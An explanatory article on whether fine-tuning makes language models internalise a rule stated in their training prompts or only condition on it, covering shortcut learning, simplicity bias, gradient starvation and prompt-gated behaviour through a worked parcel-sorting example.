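# Shortcut learning in fine-tuned language models: do they encode a stated rule or only condition on it in context?

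## What it means for a rule to be in the prompt or in the weights

A language model can apply a rule because its prompt states the rule, or because earlier training changed its weights so that it no longer needs the statement. The two cases look the same as long as the rule is in the prompt. The question of which one applies comes up mostly after fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Those examples often state the rule that their answers follow, so a developer who sees good answers afterwards may not know whether the model still needs the rule in its prompt.

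An invented parcel depot with three loading bays sends red parcels to bay 4, blue parcels to bay 1 and green parcels to bay 7. The assignment is arbitrary, so no model can have learned it from earlier training. A model that has learned the three bay numbers but not the rule will be right about one time in three. Each parcel also has a weight in kilograms, which doesn't affect its bay. Varying the weight lets a tester use parcels that were not in the training data.

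A developer could write the training item for one green parcel in two ways:

| | With the rule text | Without the rule text |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Red parcels go to bay 4, blue parcels to bay 1, green parcels to bay 7. Parcel: green, 3 kg. Bay? | Parcel: green, 3 kg. Bay? |
| Answer | 7 | 7 |

The opening sentence of the longer prompt is a stated rule, meaning text in the prompt that specifies how to produce the answers. In real training data, the rule might be a definition, an instruction, a company policy of many pages or a lookup table. Suppose the developer trains the model on thousands of items that all include the rule text, and the model then sorts new parcels without a mistake, again with the rule in every prompt. The model may have learned where green parcels go, or it may only have become good at finding a colour in a sentence and giving the number that belongs to it.

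### How fine-tuning works

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. To produce text, software uses those probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The computation depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they stay fixed in ordinary use.

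The prompt is the text a model receives before it generates any output. In many chat models, it starts with a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and a stated rule is often placed there. Information is in context if the model has it only because the current prompt contains it, and in the weights if the model's parameters encode it, so that the model can use it even when it isn't in the prompt.

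Supervised fine-tuning changes the weights by means of pairs, each made of a prompt and the desired answer. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation of a software tool for this kind of training, calls it the simplest and most common way to adapt a language model to a dataset. The quantity that training reduces is the cross-entropy loss. Write *r* for the rule text, *x* for the parcel, *y*₁ to *y*ₜ for the tokens of the correct answer and *θ* for the weights. The loss on one item is then

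$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid r, x, y_{<i})$$

For the green parcel, the answer is a single token, so the sum has one term. The loss is about 1.1 if the model gives "7" a probability of one third, and about 0.01 if the probability is 0.99. Each training step shifts the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the loss.

The training loss counts the tokens of the answer but not those of the prompt. This is the default in Hugging Face's tool for prompt-completion data. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, described it as common practice, although some commercial services let customers count prompt tokens at a reduced weight. They found that with short answers, a small prompt weight (between 0.01 and 0.5) improved results on multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) treats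 the usual weights, 0 on prompt tokens and 1 on answer tokens, as one setting among many and proposes tuning both weights.

Answer-only loss trains the model to predict the answer from a prompt that includes the rule text, but not to predict the rule text itself. The rule text still affects the probability of every answer token, and therefore which weight changes lower the loss. Including the prompt tokens in the loss would also train the model to recite the rule, which is a different skill from sending a parcel to the right bay.

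### What a model can do with the text in its prompt

In-context learning is when a model adapts to its prompt with no change to its weights. In the best-known form, the prompt contains examples. If it pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then ends with "goodbye", the model will usually reply with a French word. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) argues for a much wider definition that includes following an instruction or a description of a task. On this account, training on any set of sequences produces some kind of in-context learning if seeing the earlier part of a sequence, and not just the current item, improves the best possible prediction.

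Under this definition, the depot's rule text is needed only if the rule varies. If the depot changed its bay assignments from one training item to the next, nobody could sort a parcel without that item's list. But if the rule is fixed, the best possible predictor could have the three assignments built in and do just as well from the parcel alone. A model trained on one constant rule could therefore read the assignments from the prompt or store them in its weights, and a perfect score on similar data would not show which it does.

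There is evidence that models use information differently depending on whether it is in the prompt or in the weights. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on artificial items with two features, only the first of which determined the label. The networks saw AX and AW with one label and BW with another, and then had to label BX, which they had not seen. A network that has learned this rule gives BX the same label as BW. One that compares whole items has no basis for choosing, because BX has as much in common with AX as with BW. The networks followed the rule every time when the examples were stored in the weights, but split evenly between the two labels when the examples were in context.

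The contrast was weaker in real language models. A 70-billion-parameter model generalised from its context partly by rule, while a 1-billion-parameter model hardly did so at all. The result is four years old, and a sharp contrast probably does not hold for today's models.

More recently, Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes using identical material in *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning*. They invented words such as "brindlex" and gave them meanings through examples so that pre-training could not help, which is also why the depot's rule is arbitrary. They tested four models of roughly one to eight billion parameters with 50 examples in the prompt and, separately, after a few weight updates on the same 50 examples. When asked to recall a fact from the examples, every model scored 100% with the examples in the prompt and at most 5%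 after the updates.

In another task from Niu and colleagues, a model had to compare two numbers and then add or subtract depending on the result. After two update steps, the smallest Qwen model reached 26% from the prompt alone, 41% from the weights alone and 64% with both. In the larger Qwen models the prompt alone did better than the weights alone, but the combination did best in all four models. Niu and colleagues also report that the two routes activate "distinct sets of neurons", though in their measurements both groups were active either way, one more strongly with the examples in context and the other more strongly after weight updates. A handful of updates on 50 examples is very light training compared with an ordinary fine-tuning run, so the poor recall does not establish a limit on what weights can hold.

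### Stored, read, or stored but gated

There are three hypotheses about the model that sorts parcels perfectly with the rule in its prompt.

Fine-tuning may store the mapping from colour to bay in the weights. The model then sends a new green parcel to bay 7 even when the prompt contains only the parcel. Such a model has internalised the rule. This describes only the model's performance, so the model may be unable to recite the rule, and its weights may contain nothing resembling a sentence.

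The model may instead be reading, meaning that its answer depends on the text in the prompt and that without the text it can only guess. Fine-tuning may still have improved its accuracy with the text present, by teaching it to answer with a bare number, to ignore the weight of the parcel, or to pick out the relevant part of the rule more reliably. A shortcut is a cue that suffices on the training data but fails under the conditions the developer cares about, so relying on the text is a shortcut only if the developer needs the model to work without it.

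The mapping may also be gated, meaning that the weights store it but the model uses it only when a familiar prompt is present. Suppose that every training prompt had also begun with the line "You are the sorting assistant at Harrow depot", which contains no information about bays. If the model still sorts correctly when the rule is deleted and the line is kept, the bay numbers must come from the weights. If it starts guessing when the line is deleted too, it needed the line to use the stored mapping.

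| What the prompt contains after fine-tuning | Stored | Read | Stored but gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot line, rule and parcel | Right | Right | Right |
| Depot line and parcel | Right | About one in three | Right |
| Parcel only | Right | About one in three | About one in three |

The removal test compares a fine-tuned model's performance with and without the stated rule in the prompt. But the rule's text can also be the cue that triggers behavior learned in fine-tuning. Deleting it then removes both the information and the cue, so a drop in performance doesn't show which one the model needed.

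Gating occurs in practice. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied base models, which have had general training but not the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They fixed the first two tokens of each response, in one case a full stop with two line breaks followed by "Okay", without changing the weights. The accuracy of Olmo-3-7B on a set of mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%. These tokens contain no mathematics, so the ability must already have been in the weights.

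Wang and colleagues then showed that the training data determine what works as the cue. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a training mixture of ten billion tokens and repeated that stage of training. Opening a response with "Chicken" gave 2.4% after training on the original mixture and 37.2% after training on the edited one, about the same as "Okay" in the latter model. A similar edit made "Think duck duck goose" in the prompt roughly as effective as "Think step by step". The parallel is loose, because their cues elicit a broad ability to reason through problems, which is much larger than a three-line bay list.

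The essay *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* uses "conditionalization" for a trained behaviour that appears much more strongly when some feature of the training prompt is present. It points out that if a fine-tuned model seems unchanged under a new system prompt, the training may have failed, or it may have worked only under the old prompt.

A real model can also fall in between. It might have stored the bay for red parcels, because most of the training parcels were red, and still depend on the text for green ones. *Contrast Matters* (2026) treats the routes as matters of degree and tracks each one during fine-tuning with examples in the prompt. It measures learning in the weights by how similar a model's outputs are with random examples in the prompt and with no examples. It also measures how far the outputs follow relevant examples and how much the model simply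 copies answers from the prompt. The examples in the training prompt affected which route the model took. Copying declined over training when they were random or deliberately contrasting, and stayed higher when they all resembled the question.

### Why the difference matters in practice

The most common reason to move a rule into the weights is to save tokens. A rule in the prompt takes up tokens in every call, which is trivial for three bays but not for the long policy documents that companies give to customer-service agents and similar systems. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) aims to internalise policies partly to save computation and partly to improve reliability, because it found that performance fell mainly as the workflows in a policy got deeper.

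Developers who fine-tune to save those tokens can easily misjudge what they will get. In an online forum thread titled *Fine tuning*, a developer who had included a system message in the training data expected to be able to omit it afterwards, but found that the model behaved as trained only when the message was present. Another user reported the same. The developer had relied on a passage in OpenAI's documentation, according to which instructions might become "baked-in". That passage was about shortening the instructions in the training examples, whereas this developer had trained with the full message. Two forum posts are only anecdotal evidence, but they illustrate how developers can confuse the two columns of the depot's training item.

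OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices*, written for a fine-tuning service that the company is now winding down, recommends including the best available prompt in every training example, especially when there are fewer than 100. Without the instructions, training may require more examples because the model "has to learn entirely through demonstration". The guide also recommends that training examples match the format the model will see in use. This is sound advice for someone who will keep the prompt, but the guide does not claim that the model will work without it.

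Prompts also change after training, when another team takes over a model or builds it into a new product. *Augur* (2026), which describes a system for rehearsing reactions to product and policy changes, tested three models on the same 11 cases under two prompts. Under the deployed application's prompt, the models scored between 54.5% and 72.7%. Under a generic prompt, they named actions outside the five permitted ones, and accuracy fell sharply. The fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model was the best of the three under the deployed prompt and the worst under the generic one. With so few cases, the best and worst scores under the deployed prompt differ by only two answers, and the failures under the generic prompt were more about format than judgement. Still, someone who tested the fine-tuned model only under the generic prompt would have thought that fine-tuning did harm.

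Claims that a model has learned a policy matter most where the policy concerns safety. Some models are meant to read the policy in context instead. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents models fine-tuned to classify content under whatever policy the developer supplies in the prompt, so changing the policy requires no retraining. This takes more computation, and OpenAI concedes that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples, which never sees the policy, can still be more accurate.

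OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) makes the opposite kind of claim. OpenAI put the relevant safety specification in the system prompt, collected the model's reasoning and answers, and then fine-tuned on these with the system prompt removed. The paper says this teaches the model both the content of the specifications and how to reason about them. Because the training prompts omitted the specification, good behaviour without it is at least the right kind of evidence for this claim. If a developer left the specification in every training and test prompt, equally good scores would not show that the model had learned the policy.

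## How neural networks learn shortcuts

Any trained network can score well despite having learned the wrong rule, whether or not its prompt contains a policy. Machine-learning researchers call this problem shortcut learning.

### What makes a rule a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data like the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data. They reach this definition by elimination. Most possible rules don't fit the training data. Some fit only accidents of the particular training examples and fail on new examples from the same source. The remaining rules include the intended solution and the shortcuts. Ordinary testing can't tell these apart, because developers usually make a test set by randomly setting aside some of the data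 they collected.

In a toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the other two. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than chance when location no longer indicated the answer. A rule based on shape, location or the number of white pixels would have fitted the training pictures, since the moons were smaller as well as in different corners. Nothing in the data favoured shape, so Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

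They also describe a classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but did badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

### Shortcuts in language datasets

The best-known cases of shortcut learning in language come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). To build large training sets, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis that must be true (labeled entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that can't be true (contradiction).

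The workers who wrote the hypotheses often contradicted a premise by using "nobody" or "no", or by saying that someone was sleeping, which rules out most activities. Their neutral hypotheses tended to be longer. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, which should not be enough to predict the label. It was right on 67% of the SNLI dataset and about 53% of MultiNLI, compared with about 35% for always giving the most common label. A leading model of the time, which did see the premises, scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that the simple classifier had got right and 72.7% on the others.

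That comparison shows that the clues exist, but it is weaker evidence that the leading models depended on them, since the second group of items may also be harder for other reasons. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) tested three transformers that had been trained on full pairs, removing the premise only at test time. They scored between 35.2% and 35.8%, no better than always giving the most common label. These low scores don't rule out that the models used clues in the hypothesis when both sentences were there, because an item without a premise is unlike anything in the training data, and a model could fail on it for that reason alone.

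McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, avoided this problem by keeping the items complete and changing which rule gives the right answer. They suspected that models labelled a pair "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. If the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor", this rule gives the right label for the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" but the wrong one for "The judge paid the actor". Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs built from templates, and word-matching rules like this give the wrong label for half of them.

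BERT, then among the best models, scored 84% on MultiNLI after fine-tuning on it. On HANS, it scored between 95% and 99% on items where the word-overlap rule gives the right label. On the three groups of items where the rule gives the wrong label, it scored 16%, 4% and 16%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The training data explain much of this, since 2,158 items supported the rule and only 261 contradicted it. McCoy and colleagues doubt that BERT lacked the necessary grammar, because earlier tests had shown that it could distinguish subjects from objects. Yet it scored 0% on sentence pairs where the only difference was that the subject and object were swapped.

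Adding 30,000 HANS-like items to the training set, about 8% of its original size, brought BERT's score on HANS close to 100%. The improvement carried over only partly to sentence types left out of the added items. BERT did well on several of these but scored 0% on passive sentences where entailment was the right answer. The added data still contained many passives with the opposite label, so BERT may have replaced one shortcut with another.

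### Planted and accidental cues in newer models

These older results come from models that were tiny by today's standards, but models fine-tuned in the old way still fail on HANS. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), the fine-tuned baselines predicted entailment for 94.7% of HANS examples, although it is correct for only half.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Association for Computational Linguistics student workshop, 2026), Singh planted shortcuts in two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, trained to classify sentences as positive or negative. Singh put negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case in a chosen share of the 2,000 training sentences, then tested the models on ordinary text. Without the planted cue, Llama scored 93.2% and Gemma 91.8%. When 99% of the training sentences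 carried the cue, Llama fell to 49.0%, about chance, and Gemma to 60.2%.

A different cue did less harm. Singh put "Speaker 1:" before positive sentences and "Speaker 2:" before negative ones. At the same 99% reliability, Gemma still scored 84.2% without the prefix. Both cues predicted the label equally well, so reliability can't explain the difference.

At 99%, only 20 of the 2,000 sentences lacked the cue. Singh also ran the capitals experiment with 10,000 sentences, about 100 of which lacked it. Llama then reached 69.6% on clean text and Gemma 61.2%. The larger set also meant more training, so this doesn't show that the number of exceptions made the difference for Llama. A penalty meant to separate the cue from the task inside the network raised clean accuracy further, by exactly 10.0 points for both models, on both the capitals cue and a word-overlap cue like the one behind HANS. Four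 separate runs are very unlikely to produce identical gains, so the method needs replication before anyone relies on it.

Models can learn cues that nobody deliberately planted in their training data. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found accidental patterns in the fine-tuning data of Tülu 3, a family of open models, and looked for them in the models' behaviour. For example, the models left out their usual friendly opening line when a request contained the phrase "Write a Python function". They also gave shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian. The 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions, which share supervised fine-tuning data, had all learned such patterns. The smallest followed them most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size.

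*Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) tested how robust models are to irrelevant variations in retrieved documents, such as a change of format. Robustness mostly rose as models grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, then fell at 72 billion for three of the five kinds of variation.

Results for the strongest current models are harder to interpret. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed the nouns from inference items and measured how much of each model's above-chance accuracy remained. On MultiNLI, Qwen3.8-27B kept 63% and Grok 4.7 kept 43%, while an older model fine-tuned on the dataset kept 72%. These shares are high for sentences without nouns, but Qwen wasn't fine-tuned for this task, so it can't have learned the dataset's patterns that way. The items may have been in its pre-training data, and the remaining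 words sometimes do determine the answer. On ANLI, which people wrote to defeat models, the shares were only 14% to 38%.

Shortcuts also affect what AI agents do. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to train agents that could search the web or run code. Some of the factual training questions, where searching was useful, contained a meaningless web-index tag. When the tag appeared in simple mathematics problems, the measure of unnecessary searches rose by 39.2. In the reverse experiment, code-like tags were placed in mathematics problems during training. These tags had almost no effect on one set of factual questions and a small effect on another, although the cues were just as unevenly distributed in training. Models therefore do not always learn a shortcut when a reliable cue is available.

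### Why one sufficient cue crowds out another

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested whether a network large enough to learn every useful cue does so. They used artificial data in which each input was a list of numbers. For one number, a single cut separated the two classes, with low values in one class and high values in the other. For each of the remaining numbers, the classes alternated in five bands, so a network needed several cuts to separate them. Any one of the numbers was enough to give the right answer.

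The networks used only the simple number. Performance dropped to chance when Shah and colleagues shuffled it between examples, but didn't change when they shuffled all the others, even with 249 complex numbers and only one simple one. This preference for the simplest sufficient pattern is called simplicity bias. The networks had enough capacity and data to learn the complex numbers, since they learned them perfectly from the same number of examples once the simple number was removed from the training set.

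In a harder version of the experiment, the simple number predicted the correct label only 95% of the time, while the complex ones always did. The networks still relied on the simple number alone and scored about 95%, although using the complex ones would have let them reach 100%. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined the bias more rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

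Gradient starvation is one explanation of how this happens during training. Pezeshki and colleagues (*Gradient Starvation*, 2020) argue that a network that quickly learns one cue soon classifies most examples correctly. The gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, then becomes small for those examples, leaving too little for the network to learn the other cues.

A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose each parcel goes to one of two lorries and carries both a large coloured sticker and a small printed code, which always agree. Write *y* = +1 for the first lorry and *y* = −1 for the second. The sticker gives the model an input of 3*y* and the code an input of *y*. The model multiplies these by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, both zero at first, and adds them up. Its probability for the correct lorry is

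$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad m = 3w_1 + w_2$$

With the cross-entropy loss −log *p* and a step size of 0.1, each training step changes the weights by

$$\Delta w_1 = 0.3\,(1-p), \qquad \Delta w_2 = 0.1\,(1-p)$$

The factor 1 − *p* is the remaining error, and it is the same for both cues, whichever one reduced it. At the start *p* is 0.5, so the first step gives weights of 0.15 and 0.05 and raises *p* to 0.62. After about 100 steps *p* reaches 0.99 and the weights hardly change. By then the sticker contributes 4.14 to *m* and the code only 0.46. Without the sticker, the model's probability for the correct lorry falls to 0.61. Training for the same number of steps on parcels without stickers would have raised that probability to 0.90.

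The stronger the sticker, the less the model learns from the code. In each row below, training stops when *p* reaches 0.99 with everything present:

| Size of the sticker's input | Code's contribution to *m* | Probability of the correct lorry from the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| No sticker | 4.60 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.51 |

Even the last model would choose the right lorry from a perfectly clear code, because 0.51 is more than half. But very slight noise could make it choose the wrong one, and if the sticker and the code disagreed, it would follow the sticker.

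Pezeshki and colleagues prove a more general version of this for an idealised very wide network with two cues whose learning is linked. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the strengths of the cues, *s*₁ is the larger, and *z*₂* is the trained network's response to the weaker one, then

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_2^*}{\mathrm{d}s_1^2} < 0$$

So making the strong cue stronger reduces what the network learns from the weak one. They also point out that this can be useful if the strong cue will be there at test time, because starvation keeps the network from fitting weaker patterns that may be accidental.

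Singh had the same difficulty when trying to repair the damage. A standard remedy trains a model once, then gives the training examples it got wrong more weight in a second round of training. After the first round on the capitals data, Llama made only 7 mistakes in 10,000 examples. There were almost no mistakes to reweight, and clean accuracy did not improve.

The sticker and the code were equally reliable and differed only in the size of their inputs. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how often it points to the correct label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract and use it. A cue can be more available because, for example, it is large, appears many times, or needs little processing.

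Researchers gave networks two partly correlated cues, one right 90% of the time and the other 85%, and made the less reliable one 64 times as large. The networks relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would. A network can even prefer the less reliable cue if that cue has a large enough advantage in availability, meaning how easily the network can extract it. Deeper networks had a stronger bias. Linear models were relatively unbiased on these noisier data, but one hidden layer with a nonlinear function was enough to produce the bias. In images, a standard network favoured the colour of a large circle over the colour of a smaller square, even though the square's colour predicted the label better.

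### Whether a stated rule is a shortcut

The bay list in the parcel depot's prompt is somewhat like the sticker. It is enough to answer every training item, and a model that already follows written instructions can use it from the first training step. Once the model gets the right bay by reading the list, little error remains to train it to store the assignments in its weights as well. If the developer then deletes the list, the model guesses, much as the star-and-moon network did when location no longer indicated the answer.

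*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also treats useful text in the context as a shortcut. It compares a model that reads everything written so far in a long calculation with one that sees only the current subproblem. In the full text, the result of an inner step stays visible, and if it equals the final answer throughout training, a model can learn to copy it instead of calculating. Hiding the surrounding text prevents this. Yang and colleagues assume that learning selects the shortest rule consistent with the training data, and copying can be shorter than calculating. They prove that a model trained on full texts can then be perfect on similar texts but fail when given the subproblem alone.

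*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) also counts hints in a prompt as shortcut features. These hints, such as a remark that a famous professor favours option C, let a model answer without going through the reasoning.

But the professor may be wrong, and the copied number is right only by coincidence. The depot's list is the rule itself, so it can't give a wrong bay. Reading it is also the more flexible solution, as becomes clear when the depot changes its assignments:

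| Prompt after training | Model that reads the list | Model that uses only stored bays |
|---|---|---|
| Old list | Right | Right |
| No list | About one in three | Right |
| New list | Right | Wrong for every colour whose bay has changed |

Under Geirhos and colleagues' definition, the model in the left-hand column has learned a shortcut if the developer will drop the list, and the model in the right-hand column has learned one if the developer will revise it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a classifier that is supposed to apply whatever policy a customer supplies, so it would fail if it relied on stored answers from one policy.

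A statement of the rule can also protect against ordinary shortcuts. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) starts from cases in which a few labelled examples fit both the intended rule and a misleading one, but a sentence about the task can distinguish the two. In the case of the star-and-moon pictures, "Go by the shape" would have identified the intended rule for a learner that could read.

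The mathematics carries over less well than the general idea. In the experiments of Shah and Hermann, each cue varied from example to example and carried information about the label by itself. The depot's list is the same in every prompt, so it can't be used on its own to tell a red parcel from a green one. Reading and storing are two ways of using one cue, the parcel's colour, and differ only in where the bay number comes from, whereas the theorem about gradient starvation describes two separate cues. The theory also mostly concerns networks that start from random weights, but fine-tuning starts with a model that can already look things up in a list.

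That head start probably makes reading the more available route for a list of three bays, but not necessarily for every rule. A long policy with cross-referenced clauses is hard to apply even when the text is in the prompt. If a few kinds of case make up most of the training data, storing their outcomes may be easier than applying the policy. A model that stored them would keep giving the old answers to common cases after the developer updated the policy in the prompt.

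## Why a rule in the prompt can leave little for the weights to learn

If a model can already read the bay numbers from the depot's list in its prompt, little prediction error is left for training to reduce by storing those numbers in the weights. A short calculation shows how much is left.

### How the error sets the size of an update

Suppose the parcel depot opens a fourth bay, number 2, for yellow parcels. A model that knows the four bay numbers but not the rule now gives each of them a probability of 0.25. To get such probabilities, a language model first computes a score, or logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function then turns the logits *z* into probabilities *p*:

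$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If *c* is the correct bay, the cross-entropy loss on the item is

$$L = -\log p_c = -z_c + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

and its derivative with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where *y*ₖ is 1 for the correct bay and 0 for the others. The gradient at each logit is therefore the predicted probability minus the target. For any weight *θ* inside the model, the chain rule gives

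$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial \theta}$$

The last factor is how strongly the weight affects a logit. Even a weight that strongly affects the answer gets almost no update from an item the model already answers correctly with near certainty.

Suppose the model reads the list well enough to give the correct bay a probability of 0.98:

| | Rule in the prompt | No rule in the prompt |
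|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct bay | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Loss | 0.02 | 1.39 |
| Size of the gradient at the correct bay's logit | 0.02 | 0.75 |

At the output, an item without the rule gives a signal of 0.75, which is 37.5 times the 0.02 from an item with the rule. If a fifth of the training items lack the rule, they contribute 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.150 to the average signal, and the rest contribute 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016. The items without the rule therefore supply about 90% of the signal. Their share shrinks as the model learns to answer without the rule, and falls to 20% once the model is equally confident with and without it.

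This would explain contextual shadowing, the finding that placing information in the training prompt reduces how much of it the weights learn.

Han, He and colleagues (2026) use the same property deliberately in *From Lookups to Lessons*. They keep a 7-billion-parameter language model fixed and train a separate memory network, whose output they add to the model's logits. Because they compute the loss on the sum, the memory gets no update wherever the fixed model already matches the target, so it learns only corrections. It turned 21% fewer of the model's correct answers into wrong ones than a memory trained alone to imitate a retrieval system. When a developer fine-tunes with the depot's list in the prompt, reading the list plays the role of the fixed model, and the weights have to store only what the model gets wrong by reading.

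Animals show a similar effect. In the late 1960s, the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise came before an electric shock, then played the noise together with a light before the same shock. The rats later showed little fear of the light alone, while rats that got both cues from the start did fear it. Kamin called this blocking. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained it with the rule Δ*V* = *αβ*(*λ* − Σ*V*), where *V* is the strength of the association between a cue and the shock, Σ*V* is the total for all cues present, *λ* is the maximum the shock can support, and *α* and *β* set the speed of learning. Once the noise fully predicts the shock, the term in brackets is zero and the light gains no strength. The rats' earlier training with the noise is comparable to a language model's existing ability to follow instructions.

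### Why small gradients do not settle the matter

Small updates add up over a long training run. To see how fast, suppose the logit of the correct bay is the sum of a part that comes from reading and a stored part that starts at zero, while the other three logits stay at zero. With a step size of 0.1, each training step adds 0.1 × (1 − *p*) to the stored part. The table gives the number of steps until the stored part alone would give the correct bay a probability of 0.5:

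| Training prompt | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| No rule | 18 |
| Rule present, reading stays at its initial strength | About 990 |
| Rule present, reading improves as fast as storage | About 1,970 |

In this simple model, the rule slows storage by a factor of more than 50 but never stops it. The last row is slower because reading and storage share the same small error, and each improvement in reading shrinks that error. In a real model, they could share it much less evenly. If the remaining 2% of error comes from occasionally picking the wrong line of the list, the easiest fix may be more accurate reading, which stores nothing about the bays.

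The optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, can also undo some of the effect. Adam and its variants, the standard choices for language models, divide each weight's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. If every training item includes the rule, all the gradients are small, and dividing by a small average can produce steps about as large as they would have been without the rule. If only some items include the rule, the same average applies to items with and without it, so those without it keep most of their influence. The argument is therefore more convincing about the relative influence of items in a mixture than about the absolute size of the steps.

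*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) proves a limit that holds under this kind of rescaling, though only for idealised training in infinitely small steps. It defines a transfer ratio, which is how much the loss on another prompt falls for each unit of loss that training removes from its own data. The total fall in loss on the other prompt can't exceed the largest transfer ratio times the initial training loss. At the depot, the training items start with a loss of 0.02 and the prompt without the list has a loss of 1.39. Bringing the loss on that prompt down to 0.02 as well would require an average transfer ratio of about 68. That is possible in principle, because the ratio in the simple model above starts at 37.5 and rises when reading is held at its initial strength. But if the updates mainly improve reading, the ratio is close to zero, and larger steps won't help.

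This applies only if the model can already follow the rule from the prompt. If a long policy is so hard to apply that the model gives the correct outcome a probability of only 0.30, the gradient is 0.70, almost as large as it would be without the policy. *Gradient Starvation* gives an example of a network that used a second cue only when the easy one wasn't enough. The network, which had 500 hidden units, had to separate two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate them, it used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, it used the horizontal position and ignored the vertical one.

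### What the prompt requests and what the data show

If errors drive learning, fine-tuning should change a model less when the training prompt already asks for the behavior the answers show. Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh tested this using answer length in *Research note on window shifting training*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on sets of 500 model-written answers of a particular length, with a prefix such as "Respond briefly" or a request for great detail before each training prompt. They then measured the model's answers under many prefixes.

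The change depended on the gap between the prefix and the data. Write *ℓ*(prefix) for the average length that the training prefix produced before fine-tuning, and *ℓ*(data) for the average length of the training answers. On average, fine-tuning multiplied the length of the model's answers by roughly

$$\left(\frac{\ell_{\text{data}}}{\ell_{\text{prefix}}}\right)^{0.5}$$

When the training answers were four times shorter than the prefix would normally produce, the model's own answers became about half as long. When the prefix asked for shorter answers than the data contained, the model's answers tended to become longer. The change in length was roughly the ratio of the training length to the length the prefix would normally produce, raised to a power of 0.47 for GPT-4.1 and 0.42 or 0.43 for the four other models, including Llama 3.3 70B and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. Inoculation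 prompting relies on similar reasoning, in that a developer's training prompt requests an unwanted behaviour so that the model learns less of it.

Part of the shift came from damage to instruction following. A model trained on short answers to prompts that request very long ones can lower its loss by becoming less responsive to length requests. Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh measured how much the average answer length varied between prefixes, as the standard deviation divided by the mean. This was 0.81 before training. After training on fairly short answers, it was 0.89 if the training prompts had no prefix and 0.29 if they had asked for very long answers. As a result, contradictory prefixes had no advantage for getting the shortest possible answers. The best of them shortened answers by 19.0%, compared with 20.1% for training without a prefix.

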